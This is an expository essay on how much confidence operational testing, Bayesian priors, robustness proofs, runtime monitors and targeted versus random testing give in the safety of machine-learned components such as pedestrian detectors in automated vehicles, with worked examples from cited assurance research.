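The zero-failure bound leaves out everything an assessor knew before the tests, and in practice assessors always know something. By the time a pedestrian detector reaches its final tests, its developers have reviewed the training data, compared candidate networks and run targeted tests in fog and at dusk. They may also have added a separate system that can stop the car. Specialists in assurance cases therefore ask how much the final tests add to the confidence this earlier work already justifies.

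If the earlier work counts as evidence, a component may need far fewer tests. But an assessor who gives that work too much weight could approve a bad component after a short test.

### What clean tests add to prior confidence

Bayes' theorem combines earlier knowledge with test results, but it requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible value of the failure probability. Very few assessors could defend a prior that detailed, but they may be able to defend a simpler statement, such as being 80% confident that the detector fails on at most one image in 100,000. Many priors are consistent with that statement, and conservative Bayesian inference uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident in the detector after the tests.

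Let θ now stand for her prior confidence that the failure probability is at most ε. After n clean operational tests, she wants to claim that it is at most p, a less demanding bound than ε. The least favourable prior puts all the probability at two points:

- The share θ sits exactly at ε. Any smaller value would make a clean result more likely and so increase her confidence.
- The remaining 1 − θ sits just above p. A value between ε and p would satisfy the claim and count in her favour, while a value far above p would probably have caused a failure during the tests. A component just above p is unacceptable but as hard as possible to catch.

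The chance of n clean tests is (1 − ε)^n at the first point and practically (1 − p)^n at the second. By Bayes' theorem, her confidence in the bound p is then

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose she wants 95% confidence that the detector fails less than once in 10,000 images, and ε is one in 100,000. The zero-failure bound, which uses no prior, requires about 30,000 clean tests. With a prior, the number depends heavily on θ:

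| Prior confidence θ | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 94% | 2,100 |

The pattern is easier to follow in odds. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 95% means 19 to 1, so the tests have to multiply the odds by 4.75 to raise confidence from 80% to 95%. Every 10,000 clean tests multiply the odds by about 2.5, whatever the starting point. An assessor who starts at 94% has odds of nearly 16 to 1, so the tests have to multiply them by only about 1.2 to reach 95%.

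In this example, an assessor with 50% prior confidence needs more tests than one who uses no prior. This is because conservative Bayesian inference gives a probability that the component is safe, which the zero-failure bound does not, and it assumes the worst about the half of the prior that is in doubt. Prior knowledge reduces the number of tests needed only if the prior confidence θ is above about 56%.

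No number of clean tests can support a bound stricter than ε, because her stated belief allows even a good component to have a failure probability of exactly ε. Bounds only slightly less strict also require many tests, because the two points of the prior are then so close together that tests can barely distinguish them. With θ at 80%, a claim of 1.5 failures in 100,000 takes about 312,000 clean tests, compared with 200,000 under the zero-failure bound.

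### 69 million miles or 476 million

In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply this reasoning to the RAND calculation for self-driving cars. They use the same human death rate and treat each mile as an independent trial with a constant chance of a fatal crash. In their example, the developer aims for a car 100 times safer than a human driver, and this goal sets ε.

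An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death before she can claim, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The RAND figure was 275 million. If her prior confidence is only 10%, she needs 476 million.

A death during the tests greatly increases the mileage required. In another example from Zhao and colleagues, the claim is a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles, and the prior confidence is again 90%. Without a death, the formula gives about 186 million miles. With one death, they calculate 3.9 billion miles, more than three times what a flat prior would require.

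The required mileage is so large because a failure changes which prior is least favourable. The model includes a lowest possible death rate of one in 10^15 miles, to allow for events that no software could prevent, such as a tyre failure on a motorway. After a clean result, the least favourable prior places the believed 90% at the rate ε. After a death, it places that 90% at the lowest rate instead, because a death is almost impossible in a car that safe and is therefore very strong evidence against that rate. Raising the lowest rate to one in 10^12 miles would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles. Nobody can measure either rate, so the result after a failure depends partly on a guess.

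Zhao and colleagues also warn against reusing a worst-case prior for a different question. The prior that gives the least confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest expected failure rate. An assessor who used the first prior to estimate the expected failure rate could get an optimistic answer while believing she had been cautious.

### What can justify the prior?

The saving in miles depends on the 90%, so an assessor needs a good reason for it. Zhao and colleagues find that reason mainly in the vehicle's design. Many automated vehicles have a separate safety system with a simple job, such as stopping the car. If that system contains no learned component, engineers can verify it by conventional methods. An assessor could then ask what share of similar systems that passed the same checks proved free of safety faults over long use. She would lower that figure if she doubted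 the data, and could raise it after failure-free runs in a simulator.

Such records are usually short. Suppose 18 of 20 comparable systems proved sound, which suggests a θ of 90%. With so few systems, the true share could plausibly be as low as 72%. In the earlier example, a θ of 72% would raise the number of clean tests needed from 8,300 to about 22,200. She would also have to decide which systems are comparable, and with a new kind of network there may be none.

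A backup system's record also supports confidence in the whole vehicle, not in the detector. If the detector misses a pedestrian and nothing alerts the backup, the car will not stop.

Targeted tests can also raise θ. Suppose an assessor gives the detector a 50% chance of meeting ε. She assigns 40 of the remaining 50 percentage points to a suspected weakness with wheelchair users and 10 to everything else. The detector then passes 300 targeted tests. It would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all if it had the weakness, and would almost certainly pass them all if it didn't. The 40 points shrink to 2, and θ rises to 50/(50 + 2 + 10), or about 81%. She still needs about 16,900 operational tests, down from 32,700.

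Those 300 tests therefore replace nearly 16,000 random ones, but only because she had a specific suspicion and a believable number for it. She also can't count the same results both in θ and among the n clean tests.

### What a mathematical proof replaces

For some inputs, an assessor can get stronger evidence than a probability. Verification tools can sometimes prove that a network gives the same answer for every image close to a given one, where "close" typically means that no pixel differs from the original by more than a set amount.

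A classifier can give the same answer for every image in a region and still be wrong. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly stable but useless. A proof that the answer is constant across a region therefore establishes correctness only if the answer for the central image is correct and every other image in the region has the same true label.

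The second condition is plausible for small regions. In the real-world image collections that Dong and colleagues cite, the region around each image could usually be three to seven times wider than in typical studies before it reached an image with a different label. This pattern comes from existing collections, and a new image could still be an exception.

Where both conditions hold, the failure probability in the region is zero, so further tests there are pointless. A million tests without a failure would have given only an upper bound on that probability. But the proof provides no evidence about images outside the region, so it doesn't replace any tests there.

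The benefit depends on how much of real use falls inside the proven regions. If they covered 90% of the images a detector receives, an assessor could support an overall bound of one failure in 10,000 images by showing a bound of one in 1,000 for the rest. That would take about 3,000 failure-free tests on the remaining images, instead of 30,000 on the full range. For camera images, the covered share is probably close to zero, because a slight camera movement can change some pixels by more than the proof allows. Proofs are more promising for components with a few numerical inputs, such as speed and distance, where a manageable number of regions could cover most of real use.

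### Adding up failures cell by cell

The same article, most of whose authors work at the University of Liverpool, proposes a way to turn evidence about small regions into an overall failure probability. The Liverpool model divides the input space into cells and weights each cell's failure probability by use, as the earlier sum did for operating conditions:

λ = Σ Opᵢ × λᵢ

Here λ is the overall failure probability, and Opᵢ and λᵢ are cell i's share of real use and its failure probability. The assessor proceeds in four steps:

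1. She makes the cells small enough that every input in a cell should have the same true label.
2. She estimates how often real use reaches each cell by smoothing a sample of operational data, so that cells near many data points get more weight.
3. She runs the component on random inputs from each cell and counts the wrong answers.
4. She multiplies the two estimates for each cell, adds up the products and calculates how uncertain the total is.

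A proof can replace the third step. If it covers a whole cell, λᵢ is zero. If it covers 80% of the cell, a cautious assessor assumes that inputs are evenly spread within the cell and counts the other 20% as failures.

The researchers demonstrated the model on points in a square, which a classifier had to sort into two classes. They used 62,500 cells for their main example and repeated the exercise with sparser and denser training data:

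| Data | Error on test points | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |

If the test points are typical of real use, their error rate is an estimate of the failure probability, so the two columns should roughly agree. But the model's estimates are lower in every row, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse data.

A likely reason is how the model treats empty cells. A cell with no data point has no known correct answer, so the model uses a vote among the classifier's own answers there. If the classifier is wrong throughout such a cell, the vote produces the same wrong answer and the model counts no errors in the cell. Sparse data leave more empty cells, which would explain the larger gap. The model's 97.5% upper bound for the main example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, so it includes almost no allowance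 for this kind of error.

Images add another difficulty because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Dividing each of ten dimensions into 250 parts gives about 10^24 cells, and a photograph has thousands of dimensions. Dong and colleagues therefore compress images into a smaller set of features to estimate the operational profile. They then sample regions around images they already have, so the result covers only those regions.

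I find the formula more convincing than the numbers it has produced so far.

### Runtime checks, wrong labels and foreign roads

A deployed system has safeguards and problems that the test score does not reflect. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) includes both in one calculation. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The component is allowed to miss a stop sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the developers want 99.99% confidence that it meets this target. If they rely on tests alone, it must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 stop sign images.

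The car may also leave the conditions its developers tested it for, for example if it crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its signs. The researchers suppose that this happens in 0.05% of cases and count every one as a failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions.

Runtime checks work in the other direction. A monitor that recognises doubtful outputs can warn the rest of the system, which might slow the car down. In the example, the monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, which supports a detection rate of at least 30% at the required confidence. A GPS check catches 99% of the cases in which the car is abroad, and these make up half of all cases outside the intended conditions. The unsafe probability is then at most

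t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

where t is the upper bound on the miss rate from the tests, o the probability of use outside the intended conditions, d the share of misses that the monitor catches, and g the share of outside use that the car detects.

Wrong labels are the last element. If a test image has the wrong label, the testers may record a miss as a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, that every wrong label hides a miss, and add the share of wrong labels to t. The table shows the highest value of t that still meets the target as each element enters the calculation:

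| Evidence included | With perfect labels | With 0.1% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Plus use outside the intended conditions | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Plus the monitor | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Plus the GPS check | 0.25% | 0.15% |

Label accuracy matters more than either safeguard. With tests alone, a 0.1% rate of wrong labels reduces the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64. If one label in 1,000 is wrong and every wrong label could hide a miss, tests alone can never support a failure probability below one in 1,000, however many are run. The 30,000 clean tests in the earlier example would therefore need almost perfect labels to justify the formula's result.

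Credit for the monitor is also hard to justify, because its detection rate can be estimated only from the network's misses. The developers had about 200 misses to test it on, but a better network would produce fewer and therefore provide less evidence about the monitor.

Kläs and colleagues recommend more advanced checks for unfamiliar inputs, such as SMIRK's second network, but give them no numerical credit. They see no sound way to measure how many unfamiliar inputs such a check would catch in real use. An assessor can therefore cite the check in the assurance case as an extra defence, but not as a reason to lower the estimated risk.

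### An average that hides the fog

A single failure rate can also hide which situations the failures occur in. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate estimate for each situation, such as rain at night, and weight the estimates by how often each situation arises. They intend the method for data from vehicles in use, including those in "shadow mode", where a component processes real images but does not control the car.

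They tried it on a modern object detector and a public collection of driving images. The detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65%. The results for individual situations varied widely:

| Situation | People in the images | People found | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
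| Fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

Fog at dawn or dusk accounts for fewer than one person in 1,000, so even a complete failure there would barely change the average. Only five of 22 people were detected in these conditions. If the true detection rate were 65%, a result that low would be extremely unlikely, unless the 22 all appeared in a few similar images. Herd and colleagues mainly see a need for more data, but the result already gives a developer good reason to keep the car off foggy roads.

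The separate estimates also show more of the uncertainty. The weighted average is still 65%, but by the researchers' measure it is about 21 times as uncertain as the pooled figure. Some of this uncertainty comes from situations with little data, and some from not knowing exactly how often each situation occurs.

The prior is neutral rather than conservative. It effectively adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each situation, which raises the estimate for fog from 23% to 25%. The test images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it, yet the estimated detection rate is 33%. The method flags this estimate as highly uncertain, but an assessor who looked only at the percentage would get an optimistic impression.

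Herd and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The method treats missing a pedestrian near the car the same as missing one far away, it gives old data as much weight as new, and each condition added to the list multiplies the number of situations. It also cannot include a situation that nobody has listed, and coverage of operating conditions has the same gap.

### Wishful priors

One objection is that people can choose a prior that gives the result they want. The developer who estimates θ often wants to release the product, and conservative Bayesian inference does not protect against an inflated θ because it is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unstated.

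Suppose the evidence justifies a prior confidence of 50%, but the developer claims 94%. After 2,100 tests without a failure, the formula gives 95% confidence. Starting from 50%, the same tests would give about 55%. The tests add little in either case, so the 95% figure mostly reflects the developer's initial opinion.

Defenders reply that leaving out the prior doesn't remove the judgement. Zhao and colleagues show that a flat prior requires almost exactly as many failure-free miles as the RAND calculation. Anyone who reads the RAND result as a 95% probability that the car is safe is therefore assuming a flat prior, perhaps without realising it. An explicit θ at least gives a regulator something to challenge. This seems right, but an explicit θ helps only if the regulator can see the evidence for it and recalculate the result with a lower value.

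### When supporting evidence lowers confidence

A second piece of favourable evidence can increase confidence in a safety claim but can also, counterintuitively, reduce it. *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument with two parts, one based on testing and one on verification. In one plausible example, adding the second part cut the remaining doubt to a third of its previous level. In other cases, an entirely favourable second part left the assessor less confident than the first part alone.

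A hypothetical pedestrian detector shows how this can happen. Its test labels and the review of its training data follow the same labelling guide. A bad guide leaves out awkward cases, such as wheelchair users and half-hidden figures, which makes both the tests and the review easy to pass. Suppose that of 1,000 such projects, 500 have a safe detector and a good guide, 400 have an unsafe detector and a good guide, and 100 have an unsafe detector and a bad guide.

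With a good guide, every safe detector passes the tests, but only 5% of unsafe ones do. The review is strict and passes half of the safe detectors and a tenth of the unsafe ones. With a bad guide, everything passes both. If the two checks are otherwise independent, the numbers that remain are:

| Favourable evidence | Safe | Unsafe, good guide | Unsafe, bad guide | Share that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
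| None yet | 500 | 400 | 100 | 50% |
| Review only | 250 | 40 | 100 | 64% |
| Tests only | 500 | 20 | 100 | 81% |
| Tests and review | 250 | 2 | 100 | 71% |

Passing either the tests or the review alone increases confidence that the detector is safe, but passing the review after the tests reduces that confidence from 81% to 71%. Once the tests are passed, the main remaining danger is a bad labelling guide, and a project with a bad guide is twice as likely to pass the review as one with a safe detector. An assessor would learn more from a few hundred images labelled by people who had never seen the guide than from the review.

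Littlewood and Wright left open how often this happens with real systems. The possibility still matters for assurance cases, which may list favourable findings as if each added to the others. An assessor needs to know which assumptions the findings share.

### Judging when the evidence is enough

Much of the evidence in an assurance case does not fit into a formula. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for assurance cases in which assessors also record reasons for doubt, called "defeaters". A defeater might be that the tests covered too few conditions or that the team overlooked a hazard. The developers answer each one with further evidence or a change to the argument.

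The templates can include an explicit calculation of how these doubts affect confidence, but Bloomfield and colleagues describe the method as "very much a research topic". In many situations, they expect assessors to address the doubts until they judge that no significant ones remain. This makes the reasoning easier to inspect, although two careful assessors could still disagree about when to stop.

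People who test automated vehicles describe the same difficulty. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in six countries. The practitioners combined simulation, tests of real hardware, and tests on closed tracks and public roads, choosing among them based on the evidence they needed. For example, software simulation could be enough to check some functions, but it could not expose hardware faults or delays.

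The interviewees had no single rule for when to stop testing. They used requirements, coverage scores, collision rates and comparisons with human drivers, and some relied on engineering experience when the numbers were inconclusive. One described releases in stages, each with a mileage target. Two said that time and resources also affected how much they tested.

Song and colleagues conclude that the most fundamental problem is judging whether the evidence is sufficient, rather than producing more of it. The practitioners they interviewed could describe ways to collect more scenarios or make simulations more realistic, but they reported no generally effective way to decide what counts as safe enough or to build a convincing safety argument about a learned component. One interviewee already used structured assurance cases and still found it hard to decide what is safe enough.

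Nine interviews cannot represent an industry, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine participants through existing contacts. They also relied on the interviewees' accounts and did not inspect the companies' test records. Still, the interviewees worked on different systems in different countries, and none described a company that had replaced this judgement with a calculation.

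## Do targeted tests lower risk more than random tests?

A company cannot test forever, so it wants the tests it runs to remove as much risk as possible. Software engineers have argued for decades about which tests do this. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) traces the dispute to two classic books of the late 1970s. One recommended random testing for a program's final tests, and the other called it "probably the poorest" way to design tests.

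Researchers usually compared random testing with partition testing, in which testers divide all possible inputs into groups and run at least one test from each. The groups might be the weather conditions in a detector's operating domain, or the sets of inputs that use different parts of a program. Partition testing is targeted if testers base the groups on suspected faults, but often they only want to cover every kind of input. This difference explains many of the conflicting results.

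### The 1984 comparison

Duran and Ntafos (1984), in *An Evaluation of Random Testing*, compared the two methods by simulation. Let θ once more be the failure probability. Then n random tests have a chance of 1 − (1 − θ)^n of finding at least one failure. If testers instead run nᵢ tests in group i, which has a failure rate of θᵢ, the chance is

1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × …

For each hypothetical program, the simulation drew every group's failure rate and share of the inputs at random. Each group had a 2% chance of being bad, meaning that the program failed on more than 98% of the group's inputs. In every other group it failed on less than 4.9%. With 25 or 50 groups and one test in each, partition testing did only slightly better than random testing, even though this arrangement seems ideal for partition testing because a single test is almost certain to expose a bad group. Duran and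 Ntafos suggested that random testing may often be more cost-effective.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, repeated the simulation with 25 groups. Partition testing had a 75% chance of finding a failure, and random testing had a 66% chance. They also note that in the original study, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 partition tests, so partition testing loses its advantage if devising the groups adds more than about a quarter to the effort each test takes.

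A simple case shows why the advantage is so small. Suppose a detector meets 25 conditions equally often and fails on every image in one of them. One test in each condition is certain to reveal the failure. With 25 random tests, the chance that none falls in the bad condition is 0.96^25, or 36%, so they reveal it 64% of the time. With more conditions and equally many random tests, the figure falls toward 63% but never below it.

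### Groups drawn around likely faults

Hamlet and Taylor thought the simulation might be unfair to partition testing. Its programs failed on about 4% of inputs, far too often for released software. A group's failure rate was also unrelated to how often random tests reached that group, whereas real faults may survive because few inputs reach them. When they made random tests reach groups with high failure rates less often, random testing's effectiveness fell from 90% to as little as 77% of partition testing's.

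Another experiment placed failures in 24 "hidden" groups of inputs that random tests seldom reached. When each hidden group had at least a 1% chance of failing on all its inputs, partition testing was clearly better for programs with low overall failure rates. When the chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, presumably because most partition tests went to groups that contained no failures.

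Uniformity within the groups mattered much less. Designers of partition methods had aimed for uniform groups, in which either every input fails or none does, so that one test could represent the whole group. But making the bad groups far less uniform reduced the effectiveness of partition testing by at most 22%.

Hamlet and Taylor concluded that partition testing's advantage comes only from running more tests where failures are likely. A few groups of inputs with failure rates far above average are more useful than many neatly defined groups with ordinary rates. This favours targeted testing over pursuing coverage as a goal in itself, and it is consistent with the weak relationship between coverage metrics and faults in neural networks.

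They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on the parts of a program most likely to cause trouble, such as routines that the least experienced programmer wrote, that failed an inspection or that make a designer uneasy. For a pedestrian detector, comparable warning signs might be conditions with few training images, or images that labellers disagreed about.

### A guarantee with a small payoff

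Suspicions can be wrong, so a tester might prefer a method that never does worse than random testing. Chen and colleagues describe one called proportional sampling, in which each group receives tests in proportion to its size. If group i has a share wᵢ of the inputs, it gets n × wᵢ of the n tests, and the chance that all n tests pass is

[(1 − θ₁)^w₁ × (1 − θ₂)^w₂ × …]^n

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the groups' success rates, so it can't exceed their ordinary weighted mean, 1 − θ. The chance of missing every failure is therefore at most (1 − θ)^n, the figure for random testing. The original theorem defines a group's size as its number of inputs, but the same proof works if size is the group's share of real use. Chen and colleagues also report a proof that no other way of allocating the tests gives this guarantee for every program.

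Suppose that 10% of a detector's images come from night driving, that it fails on 3% of images overall, and that a tester can afford 20 tests. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure:

| Where the failures occur | Random tests | Proportional: 18 by day, 2 at night | Equal: 10 by day, 10 at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at night | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| Only by day | 46% | 46% | 29% |

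Proportional sampling is safe but gains little. Equal allocation is riskier because it helps only if the failures occur at night, but a tester with good reason to believe they do should use it.

The gain in experiments was similarly modest. Researchers planted errors in published programs and tried a refined version of proportional sampling, which divides the inputs into as many equal groups as there are tests. It improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at most. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional sampling makes a stronger method behave like a weaker one. Chen and colleagues reply that they never called it the best method. They recommend it to testers who know nothing about where the failures are, and accept that other allocations may be better for testers who have some of that knowledge.

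Proportional sampling also ignores how much harm a failure does. Chen and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos that accounts for it. If the tests reveal no failures, allocating them in proportion to each group's share of use multiplied by the harm of a failure there gives the best upper bound on expected harm. A condition that makes up 1% of use, but in which a failure is 20 times as harmful as elsewhere, should then get about 17% of the tests.

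### Uncertain failure rates

The proof for proportional sampling treats each group's failure rate as a fixed number. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, objects that testers do not know these rates in advance, and models them as random variables. If every group has the same fixed failure rate, partition testing and random testing are equally likely to find a failure. If the rates are independent and equal only on average, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, and up to k times as likely, where k is the number of groups. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) had reported that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect.

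A hypothetical detector shows where such a large advantage can come from. It operates in ordinary daylight 99.1% of the time and in each of nine rare conditions 0.1% of the time. In each of the ten conditions, there is an independent 1% chance that it fails on every image. Testing it once in each condition has a 9.6% chance of finding a failure. Ten random tests will almost all be in daylight, so they have only about a 1.1% chance of finding one.

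Partition testing is nearly nine times as likely to find a failure here, but the additional failures it finds all occur in conditions that make up 0.9% of use. The expected failure probability is 1% before testing. If developers fix whatever the tests reveal, ten random tests reduce it to about 0.009% and ten partition tests reduce it to zero, so both methods remove more than 99% of the expected risk.

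Gutjahr reports that partition testing also does better than random testing on a weighted count of the faults found. In this example, its advantage is less than 1% if the weights are shares of use.

### From failures found to risk left

Frankl and colleagues changed the measure because the chance of finding a failure is a poor predictor of how reliable the program will be afterwards. They assume that developers repair every failure the tests reveal, then compare how likely the repaired programs are to fail in use.

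*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a study by E. Adams of large IBM software systems, over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", which each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing one fault that causes a failure every five years reduces the failure rate as much as removing a thousand of these. *Software reliability* reports an experiment with repeated test runs in which the failure rates of individual errors also varied widely.

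Rare faults can still be dangerous in large numbers. Ten thousand faults that each cause a failure once every 5,000 years, on average, would together cause two failures a year. *Modeling the Incidence of Postrelease Errors in Software* argues that errors which survive until release often have a significant combined effect, although each is unlikely to cause a failure. A single rare fault can also matter if the result is catastrophic. A fault that causes a failure every 5,000 years, but does a thousand times as much harm, adds as much risk as one that causes an ordinary failure every five years. Hamlet and Taylor criticize partition testing, but they consider it the only way to look for catastrophic failures this rare.

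To calculate the risk left after repair, let qᵢ be the probability that an input in real use falls in failure region i, and dᵢ the probability that a test does. After T tests and the resulting repairs, the expected failure probability is

Σ qᵢ × (1 − dᵢ)^T

With random tests drawn from real use, dᵢ equals qᵢ, so testing is most likely to find the most frequent failures. Targeted tests do better if they raise dᵢ for the regions where qᵢ is large. If they raise it only for regions that real use rarely reaches, testers keep finding and repairing failures while the program barely improves, which Frankl and colleagues call the "debugger's nightmare".

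The better method can also change as testing proceeds. In one of their examples, a program has 20 groups of inputs with one failure region in each. The largest region causes a failure once in 1,000 uses and each of the others once in 10,000. Tests in the first group hit the large region 5% of the time, but tests in the other groups hit theirs only once in 100,000 attempts. The expected failure probabilities after repair are:

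| Tests | Random | Divided equally among the groups |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.00250 | 0.00226 |
| 1,318 | 0.00193 | 0.00193 |
| 10,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0019 |

The grouped tests soon remove the large failure region and then barely lower the risk further. A tester who switched to random testing after the early gains would do better than one who used either method throughout. But the best time to switch depends on which failure regions remain, which the tester does not know.

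A developer may care less about the average than about reaching a specific target. In another example by Frankl and colleagues, a program fails on 1.5% of inputs and the target is 1%. One large failure region accounts for 1% and five small ones for 0.1% each, so the developer must remove either the large region or all five small ones. Targeted testing runs six tests, one per group, with an even chance of hitting each small region, and finds at least one failure 97% of the time. Six random tests do so 9% of the time. But random testing reaches the target more often, in 5.8% of cases compared with 4.1%, because targeted testing rarely hits all five small regions.

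Random tests are unlikely to find failures in highly reliable software. If a component fails on one in ten million inputs, 10,000 random tests have a 0.1% chance of finding a failure to repair. Frankl and colleagues conclude that only tests aimed at failures offer some hope of improving such a component. However, those tests cannot show that the component has improved, and they may miss all the remaining failures.

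### One failure region and 10,000 tests

Zhao and colleagues apply the simplest version of this model to automated vehicles. They compare random driving with scenario-based testing. The vehicle has a single failure region, which it meets with probability q per scenario in real use. If a test hits the region, the developers repair it and the failure probability drops to zero. Otherwise it stays at q. After t random tests, the expected failure probability is

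q × (1 − q)^t

Now suppose the tester divides the operating domain into n groups, one for each kind of encounter, and runs t/n tests in each. The failure region lies entirely within one group, which makes up a share w of real use. If she draws tests within that group as real use would, each has a probability of q/w of hitting the region. The expected failure probability is then

q × (1 − q/w)^(t/n)

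Let q be one in 10,000, and let the tester run 10,000 tests over ten groups, so each group gets 1,000. The last column shows the result if she splits her budget and runs 5,000 tests of each kind:

| Faulty group's share of use | Random tests | Grouped tests | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 4.3 × 10^-9 | 4.0 × 10^-7 |
| 10% | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 3.7 × 10^-5 |
| 50% | 3.7 × 10^-5 | 8.2 × 10^-5 | 5.5 × 10^-5 |

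These are averages over two outcomes, since the failure region is either found and removed or missed entirely. Random testing misses it 37% of the time. Grouped testing misses it about once in 23,000 attempts if the faulty group makes up 1% of use, but 82% of the time if that group makes up half.

The two methods perform equally well when w = 1/n (10% here). When w is smaller, scenario-based testing gives the faulty group more tests than random driving would, and when w is larger, it gives the group fewer. Zhao and colleagues explain this correctly, but their closing sentence on the second case reverses the inequality and gives scenario-based testing the lower failure probability.

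The comparison supports grouped testing for faults in rare situations, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a lorry at dusk. It also supports random testing for faults in ordinary driving, which engineers may neglect because they expect it to be easy. Splitting the budget between the two gives up some of the benefit when engineers suspect the right situations, but limits the loss when they are wrong.

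All of this assumes the tests within a group are realistic. If the simulator cannot reproduce the failure, the expected failure probability stays at 10^-4, no matter how small the group's share of use is.

Targeted and random tests may also differ in cost. For rare failures in a single region, Frankl and colleagues show that targeted testing lowers risk more if its hit rate multiplied by the number of tests the budget allows is higher than the same product for random testing. If a staged encounter costs 20 times as much as a random one, it must be more than 20 times as likely to hit the failure region.

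*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) shows that even an ideal partition method can be less efficient than random testing if each of its tests takes too long. In the paper's model, every group contains either only failing inputs or only passing ones, and the method tests each group exactly once. It can cover groups that together contain a share x of all inputs sooner than random testing only if each of its tests takes less than 1/(e·x·(1 − x)) times as long as a random test, where e is about 2.718. For 90% of inputs the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, an ideal one must take less than 41 milliseconds.

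### When the repair is a new round of training

The model also assumes that a repair removes the whole failure region and creates no new failures. Frankl and colleagues admit that this is not always true even for ordinary programs. The assumption is less plausible for a learned component, because retraining can change any of its outputs.

A small change to the model allows for this. Let D be the probability that the tests find the failure region, r the share of the region that retraining removes, and s the probability of new failures that retraining creates. The expected failure probability after testing and retraining is

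q − D × (r × q − s)

A rough value for r is two-thirds, about the share of similar errors that retraining corrected in the experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues. If retraining creates no new failures, random testing in the example above leaves an expected failure probability of 5.8 × 10^-5. Grouped testing leaves 3.3 × 10^-5 if the faulty group makes up 1% of use. Grouped testing was about 8,500 times better with perfect repairs, but it is less than twice as good with partial repairs because almost all the remaining risk comes from failures that retraining didn't correct.

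New failures could reverse the result. If s exceeds r × q, about one in 15,000 here, retraining does more harm than good on average. In that case, a method that finds more failures increases the risk because it triggers more retraining. The developers might not notice, because rerunning the targeted tests would check the old weakness, while the new failures could be anywhere. To rule out new failures at that rate with 95% confidence, they would need about 45,000 random tests with no new failures.

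After a failure in fog, for example, developers can avoid some of this danger by excluding fog from the operating domain or adding a hand-written rule that slows the car. Either measure leaves the network's other outputs unchanged.

Targeted tests do have one advantage for retraining that the formula leaves out. If the faulty group makes up 1% of use, 1,000 tests in that group produce about ten failures on average, while 10,000 random tests produce about one. Ten different images that trigger the same weakness should be a better guide to new training data than one.

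But targeted tests may also mislead developers. Frankl and colleagues warn that a developer who knows which group a failed test came from may repair the failure only within that group. For example, if testers discover in night scenes that a detector misses people with umbrellas, the developers might collect only night images, and the detector could still miss people with umbrellas by day.

The model's last important assumption is that testers notice every failure. Wrong labels can hide failures, and targeted tests often use the images that are hardest to label, such as those of half-hidden figures at dusk.

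### What data would settle the question

For a given detector, the answer depends on quantities that its developers can partly measure. They can use recorded traffic to estimate how much of real use each group accounts for. To check how well the targeted tests match the faults that matter, they can collect failures from real use or from a large random sample, and compare how often targeted tests and ordinary driving hit each known failure region. Using only failures that the targeted tests found would make those tests look better than they are.

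Developers can also measure the effects of retraining. They can estimate r by keeping some of the failing images out of the new training data and checking how many the retrained network gets right. To estimate s, they can run the old and new networks on the same large random sample of images. They need to label only the images on which the two networks disagree, because a new failure must involve a changed output. This greatly reduces the work of checking a sample of 45,000 images or more.

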